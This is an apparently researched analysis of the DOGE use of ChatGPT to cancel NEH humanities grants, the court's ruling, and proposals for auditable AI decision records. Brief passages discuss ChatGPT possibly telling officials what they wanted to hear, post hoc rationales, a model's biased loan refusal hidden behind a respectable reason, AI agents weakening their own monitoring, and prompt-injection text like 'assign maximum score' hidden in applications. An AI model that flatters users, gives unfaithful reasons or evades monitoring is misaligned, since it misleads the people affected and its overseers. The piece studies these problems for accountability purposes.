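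A refused applicant needs more than plausible reasons. Garcia would get a letter about his debts, and everything in it would be true. With only one version of his application, he could not see that religion had made the difference, and he might spend a year paying off his debts. His lawyer would have no reason to suspect discrimination, and a tribunal that judged only the stated reason would probably uphold the refusal. In the EU, the letter would also fall short of the explanation that the CJEU requires for solely automated decisions.

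Questioning a language model also differs from questioning a human official. Officials have some reason to be truthful because they risk punishment for giving a false account. Serena Wilson's account of Robodebt to the Ombudsman, for example, led to a finding of serious corrupt conduct nine years later. Cross-examination can also expose officials who are not truthful. A language model faces no punishment, and if a tribunal asks it to explain itself again, its second explanation may be no more faithful than the first.

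The tribunal should question the bank, because the bank faces consequences. It can ask what the bank did to check the reason before putting it in a letter. The bank could answer properly if it had run Garcia's application repeatedly, with and without the sentence about religion, and kept the results. If it had only copied the model's reasoning, it would know what the model wrote but not why the model refused him.

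## How ChatGPT was used to cancel American humanities grants

In the spring of 2025 an American official named Justin Fox asked ChatGPT about more than a thousand grants and pasted its reasons into a list of grants to cancel. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and several grant holders sued. Colleen McMahon (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan, declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She cites enough emails, spreadsheets and depositions for a reader to follow the decision to cancel the grants almost day by day.

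Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Trump had also ordered agencies to stop funding "gender ideology", environmental justice, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. In February he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with DOGE.

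The NEH usually awards grants through a slow process. Outside experts judge each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair makes the final decision. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants. In the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

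### From staff ratings to termination letters

The cancellations took about two months from the first review to the last letter:

1. From February, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how far they involved DEI, environmental justice or gender ideology. The ratings were high, medium, low and N/A (not applicable).
2. By 12 March, Fox had run his own keyword search on the grant descriptions. His terms included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he later admitted were subjective.
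3. On 12 March, Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh met the NEH's leaders. Cavanaugh sent them a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term, with about $322 million still unspent. Wolfson sent back the staff ratings the next day.
4. Fox put descriptions of grants that staff had rated N/A through ChatGPT.
5. He combined the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers in one spreadsheet, which had a yes-or-no column for DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale".
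6. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent the termination letters.

Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government, grant-making or the humanities before. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the short description of each project, the size of the grant and the money left. They did not open the applications.

### Which grants ChatGPT judged

Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

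Press accounts of this step differ. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that DOGE used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted DEI. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that the two men used it to scan the grants for keywords. In McMahon's account, the keyword search came earlier and was separate, and ChatGPT was used to find DEI in grants where the agency's own staff had found none.

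Fox did not need ChatGPT for grants that staff had rated low, medium or high. He marked them all as involving DEI, according to the list of exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. The American Historical Association, another plaintiff, adds in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* that he labelled them "NEH identified DEI involvement".

The spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers covers 1,162 grants. Some may have had a rating other than N/A, since McMahon does not state outright that all of them were rated N/A, and in places she writes that Fox submitted "each" description. She also does not give the total number of yes answers.

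Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination", so his procedure could correct errors in only one direction. ChatGPT might find a connection to DEI that staff had missed, but nobody asked it whether any grant they had rated "low" out of caution had anything to do with DEI.

### Three accounts of the same decision

Two of the grants show how little the government's various reasons had in common.

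| | Plastics in American cities | Manuscripts attributed to Moses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | A history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980 | Recovering damaged ancient texts, left out of the Hebrew Bible, with special imaging |
| Staff rating | N/A, if Fox kept to his procedure | N/A, if Fox kept to his procedure |
| ChatGPT's rationale | The industry influenced city officials in its favour, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. "#DEI" | The texts give insight into Jewish thought |
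| Standard termination letter | The grant no longer fits the agency's priorities and breaks its terms, and the money is needed for the president's agenda | The same |

ChatGPT's summary of the plastics project is accurate, but nothing in it leads to the conclusion that the project is connected to DEI. Without the hashtag at the end, no reader would guess that the summary was meant to show such a connection.

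In its rationale for the Moses project, ChatGPT at least cited Jewish thought, which Fox would have counted as a minority subject. When lawyers asked how he decided what a minority was, he answered that it was anything focused on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". But Jewish thought may not have been the reason for the yes. ChatGPT also said yes to an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. If that was enough, the Moses project might have got a yes with any ancient people in its description.

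The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It accused recipients of failing to comply with their grant agreements, although DOGE had not checked whether any of them had. It also cited a presidential order on shrinking the bureaucracy, rather than the orders on DEI and gender ideology that had started the review. In May 2025 DOGE announced on social media that future NEH money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which was closer to the reason in its spreadsheets.

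Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. The NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it. The government cancelled the grant on 3 April, four weeks before it was due to start. She could not have learned from the standard letter how her grant had been selected for cancellation, and she might reasonably have wondered which term she had broken.

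### A yes condemned a grant, but a no rarely saved it

DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had a DEI label from the staff ratings or ChatGPT, and roughly 420 had no such label.

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. If so, the 40 grants kept all came from the roughly 460 that DOGE had not labelled as DEI, and it cancelled around nine in ten of those.

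These figures are approximate, but they suggest that ChatGPT's answer made little difference to most grants. Many that were given a "DEI Rationale" would very likely have been cancelled without one. The plastics historian, for example, would probably have lost the grant even if ChatGPT had answered no. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" after the Biden years. Wolfson recalled that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that merely didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

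McMahon nonetheless found that DOGE had cancelled the 1,057 labelled grants solely because of DEI. The government had conceded much of this. The law did not require her to separate DEI from the grants' link to Biden as a motive, because she held that cancelling grants for that link was also unconstitutional.

The label may have been decisive for archival projects. Most of the grants that survived were for such projects, including the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage supposedly promotes DEI. That grant might have had a chance of surviving if ChatGPT had answered no.

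### Did ChatGPT tell Fox what he wanted to hear?

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please its users. She writes that this "would hardly be surprising". Her evidence is the poor quality of the rationales. The suggestion is conjecture, and her ruling does not depend on it.

Experiments with hints have shown that language models sometimes adopt a user's opinion without acknowledging it. But ChatGPT answered no when Fox asked about a project in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. The prompt, as quoted in court, also did not indicate that anyone would lose money if ChatGPT answered yes.

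The question's wording alone may explain the answers, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, identity or access to knowledge. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", presumably meaning that it would suit many kinds of visitor.

The format Fox required made matters worse, because it put the answer first and an explanation of about a sentence after it. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so once it has written "Yes" it tends to continue with something that supports a yes. Unless the model worked through the question in hidden text first, its explanation was post hoc and could not have influenced its answer.

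To test the conjecture, a researcher would first need to know whether Fox put all the descriptions into one conversation. If he started a new conversation each time, and ChatGPT kept no memory between them, it could not have learned from the repeated requests. The researcher could then run each of the 1,162 descriptions again several times, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected if ChatGPT was pleasing Fox | Expected if the question was too broad |
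| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a new conversation for each grant | Fewer yes answers, if Fox had used a single conversation | About as many |
| Add that the user hopes to keep the grants | Fewer yes answers | About as many |
| Define DEI and ask whether it is the project's main aim | Some yes answers for unrelated projects such as the plastics history | Almost no yes answers for unrelated projects |

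Both explanations could be partly right, and the results would show how much each contributes. Asking for the explanation before the answer would show how much harm the format did.

The test requires the same version of ChatGPT, but McMahon's opinion doesn't give the version or the settings. The prompt is also slightly uncertain. In the fuller wording that ACLS published, Fox also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the plastics rationale begins with "This description" and runs to nearly 180 characters, and the answer about the West Texas veterans begins with "This initiative". Either ChatGPT did not follow the prompt or Fox used a different one for some grants.

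### What the first 27 documents left out

An American court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered. The government gave McMahon 27 documents and said they were the complete record. They contained no criteria for choosing which grants to cancel and did not show who had made the choices. Nothing in them came from DOGE or mentioned keywords or ChatGPT.

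In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record. She ordered the government to produce the rest and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence from everyone involved in the decision. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and in January 2026 lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. McMahon later found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for records in good faith.

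The new evidence changed the result on one of the main claims, that DOGE had acted without authority. In July 2025, before this evidence was available, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove the claim. In May 2026 she decided it in their favour without a trial, because the documents left no real dispute about what had happened.

The 27 documents and the letters formed the kind of tidy but misleading record that Brandes warned about, and exposing it took files from outside the NEH. Those files existed largely because Fox pasted ChatGPT's answers word for word into spreadsheets and emailed the merged lists to the NEH. If he had read the answers on screen and typed only "cancel" beside each grant, the plaintiffs might never have learned that he had used ChatGPT. Someone could also have edited the spreadsheets afterwards, a weakness that proposals for tamper-evident grant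 records try to remove.

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for this. She criticised the officials but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. Fox testified that he used Signal for arrangements such as where to meet, and that the real work took place by email and on government phones, but nobody can now check this. Plaintiffs with less written evidence would have had the same difficulty proving what deleted messages contained, and might have lost the case.

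### The chairman who signed and the officials who decided

Congress gave the chair of the NEH the power to award its grants. On 12 March 2025, the day of the first meeting with DOGE, the chair left at Trump's direction, and McDonald, the agency's senior lawyer, took over as acting chairman. His name appeared at the bottom of the termination letters three weeks later.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and that he would prefer McDonald to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House. He called the claim a tactic to make McDonald hurry.

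McDonald replied on 1 April. He asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales he was reading. When lawyers told him, he said AI was not an appropriate tool for identifying grants to cancel. They showed him several rationales, and he agreed that some made no sense. One concerned a project to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI for promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

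DOGE drafted the letters and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. McDonald let DOGE use his name, but he did not type the signature and presumed that someone at DOGE had. The letters told recipients to write to him with urgent questions, but he could not have explained how DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel. The NEH's chief information officer wrote to one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him had not realised it was happening.

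In his deposition McDonald maintained that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, and concluded that his only decision had been to let his name appear. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones, and Wolfson admitted that the email of 1 April was hard to reconcile with McDonald's claim.

That may slightly understate his part. According to ACLS, one of the exhibits is a spreadsheet in which McDonald and Wolfson recommended grants to keep, so some of the 40 remaining grants may have been kept because of him. He could also have refused to let the letters go out under his name, which would at least have forced DOGE to send them under its own. But in every known disagreement between them, DOGE got its way.

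The signature still misleads people. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* states that McDonald cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates. The letters gave that impression, but McMahon rejected it.

Who made the decisions mattered legally because no law gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. The president's orders told DOGE's teams to advise agency heads, and government lawyers had assured the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. McMahon therefore held that the cancellations had no legal effect. If McDonald had made the decisions himself, the plaintiffs would have needed another argument on this point, but their constitutional claims would have survived because they concerned the reasons for the cancellations.

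### The government's defence

The government argued that a newly elected administration may change what public money supports. Governments routinely do this, and federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, to the extent the law allows. The Supreme Court has also held that the government does not have to fund every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that the administration could favour other subjects in future grants.

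She rejected the argument as it applied to grants already awarded, partly because Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE treated these subjects as grounds for cancellation. Even a perfect classifier would have picked out projects that Congress specifically wanted the agency to fund.

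McMahon's other reason was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for what private scholars and institutions want to say, and recipients must state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. Officials may not withdraw such support because they dislike a viewpoint. She held that DOGE had done so with grants it associated with DEI, and that it had also penalised people for a perceived link to the Biden administration.

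According to McMahon, the officials' motive counts even if they were mistaken about the grant. It therefore did not matter that a whale skeleton arguably expresses no viewpoint on diversity, and ChatGPT's errors did not help the government. The errors also made it easier for all the recipients to sue together, since the court did not have to examine what each project was about.

She also found that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment. Fox's keywords included ethnic groups and sexual orientations, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT gave race, sex or another protected characteristic as its reason. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed after the Civil War, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race".

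McMahon also compared the West Texas veterans' project with a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, which ChatGPT did label as DEI. The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than a test that changes only ethnicity. But the plaintiffs did not need to show what caused ChatGPT to apply the label, because the reason in its output was unlawful in itself and Fox had adopted it. The government replied that it had not classified anyone by race and had only wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had assessed any grant's merit.

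### Whose reasons were they?

The government's lawyers also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers who blame AI for invented citations in their briefs. She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" in a passage that WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) also quotes. DOGE had picked ChatGPT, written the question and used the answers.

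Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant where he had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed and kept the grant. He had also done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

McMahon's rule is that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in an official action, they count as its own under the constitution. The rule is sensible because the opposite one would reward officials for knowing as little as possible about their software. It does not bind other judges, because it comes from a trial court. It also relies partly on Fox having adopted ChatGPT's reasons and later defended some of them. If software sent out the letters by itself, no official would have adopted its reasons that way, and a court would have to rely on which tool the government chose and what it asked.

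### Since the judgment

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected, and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment or decide how much the government owed. On the day of the ruling, WTOP News reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

An appeal would probably focus on whether McMahon had the power to hear the case. The government argues that disputes over grant money are contract disputes and belong in a special court, the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that partly support this view. She read them as covering claims for payment and claims under the general law on agency decisions, but not claims that officials had violated the constitution or acted without authority.

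Later developments mostly support her reading on free speech. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*, an appeals court decision that McMahon had relied on. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that the appeals court's decision lets ordinary federal courts hear claims about viewpoint discrimination but sends other claims to the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court's refusal does not endorse that decision, and another appeals court has lifted an order that had blocked Trump's policies on DEI. Ferrarin's *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a third appeals court refused to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the administration from ending grants solely because of the president's current priorities. The NEH had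 given much the same reason in its letters.

Recipients who are still unpaid may have to sue again. William Goldstein was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer when DOGE cancelled his $60,000 grant, with $10,000 still unpaid. The judgment removes the government's reason for withholding the money. If the NEH still does not pay, he may have to ask the Court of Federal Claims to order payment.

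## Proposals for records of AI decisions that outsiders can check

Lawyers could trace the humanities cancellations to ChatGPT because Fox had emailed its answers to the agency, although the government's first 27 documents did not include them. Other people with a grievance may have no such emails to rely on. Some researchers therefore want agencies to record their decisions as they make them, in a form that outsiders can check.

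*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a record for agencies that fund research. A language model scores each application and gives reasons, and a human panel then decides which projects to fund. The agency has good reason to keep the model and its scoring guide secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to the model instead of planning better research. Applicants still have good reason to want proof that the agency used the model and guide it had approved.

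### From an application to a signed record

Suppose a historian sends in her application as a PDF. The agency would process it in six steps:

1. Software calculates a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
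2. The software cleans the file. It strips out hidden text, comments and anything else a human reader would not see, and it looks for instructions to the model such as "assign maximum score". It reports what it found and calculates a hash of the cleaned text.
3. The agency loads the model into secure hardware, a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the memory there, so the cloud company that owns the computer cannot read or alter what is inside.
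4. The processor calculates a hash of everything the agency has loaded, including the model, the scoring guide and the prompt. It signs this hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it. The signed statement is an attestation, and an outside verifier compares it with a public list of approved versions.
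5. The model reads the cleaned text and produces scores, reasons and notes on where it is uncertain. The hardware calculates hashes of the complete input and of the output.
6. The hardware signs the whole record, and the agency adds it to a log that reveals any later deletion or change.

Bicakci calls the result an attested evaluation bundle. In slightly simplified notation, it contains:

$$\{H_{\text{file}},\;H_{\text{clean}},\;H_{\text{input}},\;H_{\text{output}},\;M,\;A,\;t,\;O\}\;+\;\text{signature}$$

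The four H terms are the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output. M is the hash of the loaded software, A the attestation, t a time stamp from an outside authority, and O the output itself. The historian can calculate the hash of her own copy of the PDF and see whether it matches. An auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved model and guide without seeing either.

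According to the paper, the bundle should also include the cleaning report, but the list of signed items omits it. An agency that adopted the design would need to add it to that list, because otherwise someone could edit the report afterwards.

The paper does not describe a working version, but the main parts exist. Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in secure hardware and publishes which versions it has approved.

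The public list of approved versions matters as much as the hardware. The agency signs and publishes the list when it adopts its policy, so it cannot later claim that it had approved a different version. But an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator or standards body to keep it. The log also needs to be kept independently. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep records where the system they describe cannot change them.

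### Why not a mathematical proof?

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. The manufacturer could lose control of its keys, or a flaw in the chip could let a skilled attacker forge a signature.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove this dependence. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, and anyone can check it without repeating the calculation or seeing the model. But to create the proof, a computer has to express the model's calculation as equations and do a lot of extra cryptographic work on them. A language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) typically performs about 30 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it reads. Reading an application of 10,000 words and word parts would therefore take about 300 trillion multiplications, before any work on the proof.

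Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for some neural networks. Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters, but gives no figures.

### What the bundle would expose

The design addresses six threats. The bundle would expose some of them, but the agency has to rely on secrecy, cleaning or encryption for the rest.

| Threat | Would the bundle expose it? | What could still go wrong |
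| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants write for the model | No. The agency relies on keeping the model secret | Applicants can learn from which projects get money |
| An application contains hidden instructions | Partly. The cleaning software reports the tricks it recognises | New tricks get through |
| Staff change the scores afterwards | Yes. The signature no longer matches | An attacker obtains the signing key |
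| The agency uses the wrong model or guide | Yes. The hash is not on the approved list | The list itself is wrong |
| Staff give the model an altered application | Yes, if an auditor repeats the cleaning and compares the hashes | Someone alters the file before the software calculates the first hash |
| The cloud company reads the model or guide | No. Encryption is meant to prevent it | An attacker works out secrets from timing or power use |

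Language models create a risk that is not on this list, because they can give the same application different scores in different runs. A valid bundle proves only that one run produced one set of scores, so an official could run a disliked application five times and log only the lowest result. If the hardware numbered its runs, a missing number would reveal an unlogged run.

A valid bundle can also document a bad decision. Bicakci stresses that attestation does not show that the model is unbiased or that the scoring guide rewards good research. If Fox had run his question about DEI through such a system, it would have produced a valid bundle for every humanities grant he asked about.

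The bundle also does not show how the panel used the model's scores. Members would receive it with the original application, record their decision separately and note any disagreement with the model, but a panel that spent ten seconds on each application could leave the same record as one that debated for an hour. Having members score each application before they see the model's scores would give better evidence of independent judgement.

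### Checking a stated reason against the rules

The bundle preserves the model's reasons but does not test them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a program that tests whether the reason given in an official notice fits the law. It was tried on CalFresh, California's version of the main American food-aid programme. A county that refuses, cuts or stops this aid must send a notice explaining the legal basis, which is often the only explanation recipients see. The program needs only the notice, the facts and the rules, so it works the same way whether a person or a machine made the decision.

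OpenAI's o1 language model first translates the state's manual of eligibility rules into logical statements, each with a reference to its source, and then translates the reason in the notice into the same vocabulary. The researchers add the facts of the case, which they took from published appeal decisions because they did not have the original files. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, checks whether the rules, facts, reason and outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of rules that clash with the rest.

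In one case, San Diego County stopped the aid of a man who lived alone, on the ground that his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month at the retailer Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, which made $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082 and this rule:

> If gross income is above the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible.

The man's income was above the limit and the county had stopped his aid, so the solver found no contradiction and the notice passed. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the right rule.

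The man had not disputed the figures at his hearing. He said someone had told him that his unemployment benefit would not count as income. Under the manual, it does count, but the researchers' example tests only the rule on the income limit, so it would not have settled his complaint.

### How well the checker works

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases, ten in each of five areas of the rules. They ran every case twice, once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed.

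| Area | Correct verdicts out of 20 | Score for naming the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 0.51 |
| Student status | 18 | 0.64 |
| Savings and other resources | 20 | 0.72 |
| Residency | 20 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 20 | 0.83 |

These figures add up to 98 correct verdicts out of 100, although the paper gives a total of 97.7%. The score in the last column would be 1 if the program always listed only the right rule. The researchers report that the right rule was consistently on the list. If so, a score of 0.51 means the lists for income cases typically had about three rules, and a lawyer would still have to pick out the relevant one.

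The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because reversing the outcome of a refusal produces an obvious error, such as "your income is too high, so we have approved your claim". Real faulty notices are more likely to contain a wrong figure or overlook an exception, and the researchers did not create such cases.

Sunny (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, compared an earlier version of the program with the rulings of the judges who heard the appeals, and the two matched in 42 of 43 cases. This should be stronger evidence, because the judges had overturned some of the counties' decisions. But in one worked example, the program classified a notice's explanation as legally insufficient even though the recipient's income was over the limit and the notice gave that as the reason. It apparently did so because the case file listed the recipient as eligible.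 If Sunny coded other cases in the same way, the match with the judges' rulings may not show that the program can identify a bad notice.

Translating the rules is difficult too. When Sunny gave o1 a template to follow, it translated each of three test rules correctly in 27 to 29 of 30 attempts, but with minimal instructions it did so in only 1 to 3. Newer models probably do better. A lawyer would still need to check every rule, because one mistake affects all the cases that depend on it. Even one of the thesis's reference translations is wrong. It makes everyone with a low enough income eligible, although another rule excludes people who live outside the county, so a correct refusal of a poor applicant from elsewhere would look like a contradiction.

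The program also depends on being given the right facts. In April 2019, Los Angeles County stopped a woman's food aid because she had supposedly not completed a required report. At her hearing more than a year later, the county conceded that she had sent it on time. A missing report is a valid ground for stopping aid, so a checker that took its facts from the county's file would probably have approved the notice.

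### A biased refusal that passes both checks

Even if a bank used both systems, they might not catch a biased loan refusal when the AI model it relied on gave a respectable reason. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of a fictional loan application from Miguel Garcia, citing his debts, but approved another version that differed only in a sentence about his religion.

The signed bundle would be valid. The application would match Garcia's copy, the model would be on the approved list, and nobody would have altered the output. The bundle would prove that the model gave his debts as the reason.

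The result of the second check would depend on how the bank had written its rules. Suppose the rules allow the bank to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and Garcia's are 45%. The refusal would pass, and so would an approval of the other version of his application. If the rules instead require the bank to refuse everyone above 40%, the checker would flag the approval. A bank that checked its approvals as well as its refusals might therefore discover that some applicants were getting exceptions, but the refusal of Garcia's application would still look correct.

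Sunny acknowledges that the program will pass a decision driven by a hidden factor if the stated reason is legally acceptable. The program tests whether the bank has a justification for refusing Garcia, so he would still not have an explanation for the refusal.

### Running the decision again

If the bank had kept the application and the model, an auditor could expose the bias by rerunning the application with only the sentence about religion changed. Bicakci's bundle contains only hashes of the application and the model, so the bank would have to store both separately. The auditor could use the hashes to confirm that the stored model was the one that had refused Garcia. If the bank ran the model in secure hardware again, the auditor could submit altered applications without seeing the model.

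The auditor could also test the model's stated reason by lowering Garcia's debts and seeing whether the model now approved him. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere ran a similar test on language models that match patients to clinical trials. They edited the records of patients whom a system had found ineligible so that its stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the records through the system again. If those had been the full reasons, the patients should now have qualified.

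The best system changed its decision in 65% of cases and the worst in only 27%. The researchers also asked one system to list everything that would have to change for the patient to qualify, but this raised its rate only from 49% to 58%. Some failures may be due to bad edits, since a clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. In others, the system may have had another sound reason that it did not mention. A patient who fixed the stated problem and reapplied would then be refused again.

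The same researchers built VERDICT, a system in which a language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements, and a solver works out whether the patient qualifies. The solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the result. Once the logical statements are fixed, changing those facts always reverses the result, because the solver, not the language model, determines it.

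VERDICT was also more accurate on both sets of test cases than the systems the researchers compared it with. In one set, its answer differed from the official one for 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. Only 10 of these differences came from misreading the text, while 31 came from how it treated information missing from the patient's record. VERDICT lists its assumptions about missing information, so a doctor can correct them.

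A bank could build a loan system this way and leave religion out of the rules, but religion might still affect the outcome if the language model described the same work history as stable for one applicant and unstable for another of a different religion. An auditor would therefore have to rerun the model's translation of the application as well as the solver's calculation.

### When a rerun gives no clear answer

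A single rerun proves little, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model approved one version of Garcia's application in 30% of runs and the other in 80%, about 20 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the auditor would need about 400 runs of each for a good chance of detecting it. The bank can make reruns more repeatable by recording the settings and random numbers the model used, though small differences in hardware may still change the answer.

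The auditor might also find that the model approves the unchanged application in half the runs. Garcia's refusal would then have been close to a coin toss, and he could object to that without proving that religion influenced the decision.

An auditor cannot rerun a decision if nobody has kept the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly replace their models, and customers who use them over the internet do not get a copy. After a company withdraws a model, the signatures in old bundles remain valid, but the hash may identify a model that no auditor can run. An agency can avoid this problem by choosing a model it can download and store. Otherwise, its contract should require the supplier to keep the old version available until the time for appeals has passed.

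### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires much less than a signed bundle and a preserved model. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

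Like the Act's other rules on high-risk systems, these duties start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because legislators fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the dates are the same for suppliers and users. The exemption for unchanged systems that private lenders already use also covers logging.

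Six months is a short time in a dispute. The woman in Los Angeles appealed eight months after the county stopped her aid, and CK's case over her phone contract lasted for years. An organisation that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed could easily have none left by the time a court asked for them.

The three articles also do not require anyone to sign the logs, store them independently or preserve old models. Scoring research grants does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agency like the one in Bicakci's design would probably not have to log anything under these rules.

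### Could AI make government easier to review?

The proposals so far are meant to make AI decisions as open to review as human decisions. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make government easier to review than it is now.

Modern governments depend on experts whose work judges and legislators struggle to follow. American courts have responded by checking whether an agency kept a record, followed the right procedure and gave reasons. Caputo thinks each new requirement has made individual decisions easier to review but the system as a whole harder to understand. For example, a recent revision of the American standard for fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

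Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand why an agency acted and who was responsible. AI could help by writing each applicant a specific explanation instead of a form letter, or by answering legislators' questions about a huge file. One AI system could check all of another's decisions, while human inspectors can only check samples. If a court overrules one official, thousands of others may carry on as before, but a correction to a shared model affects every later case. Mistakes in a shared model spread in the same way, as happened with Robodebt, a much simpler program.

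The article proposes three changes to American law:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on, covering its purpose, data, test results, later changes and the officials responsible for it.
- An agency would have to give notice when an update materially changed the system's decisions, for example by lowering the approval rate or relying on different factors.
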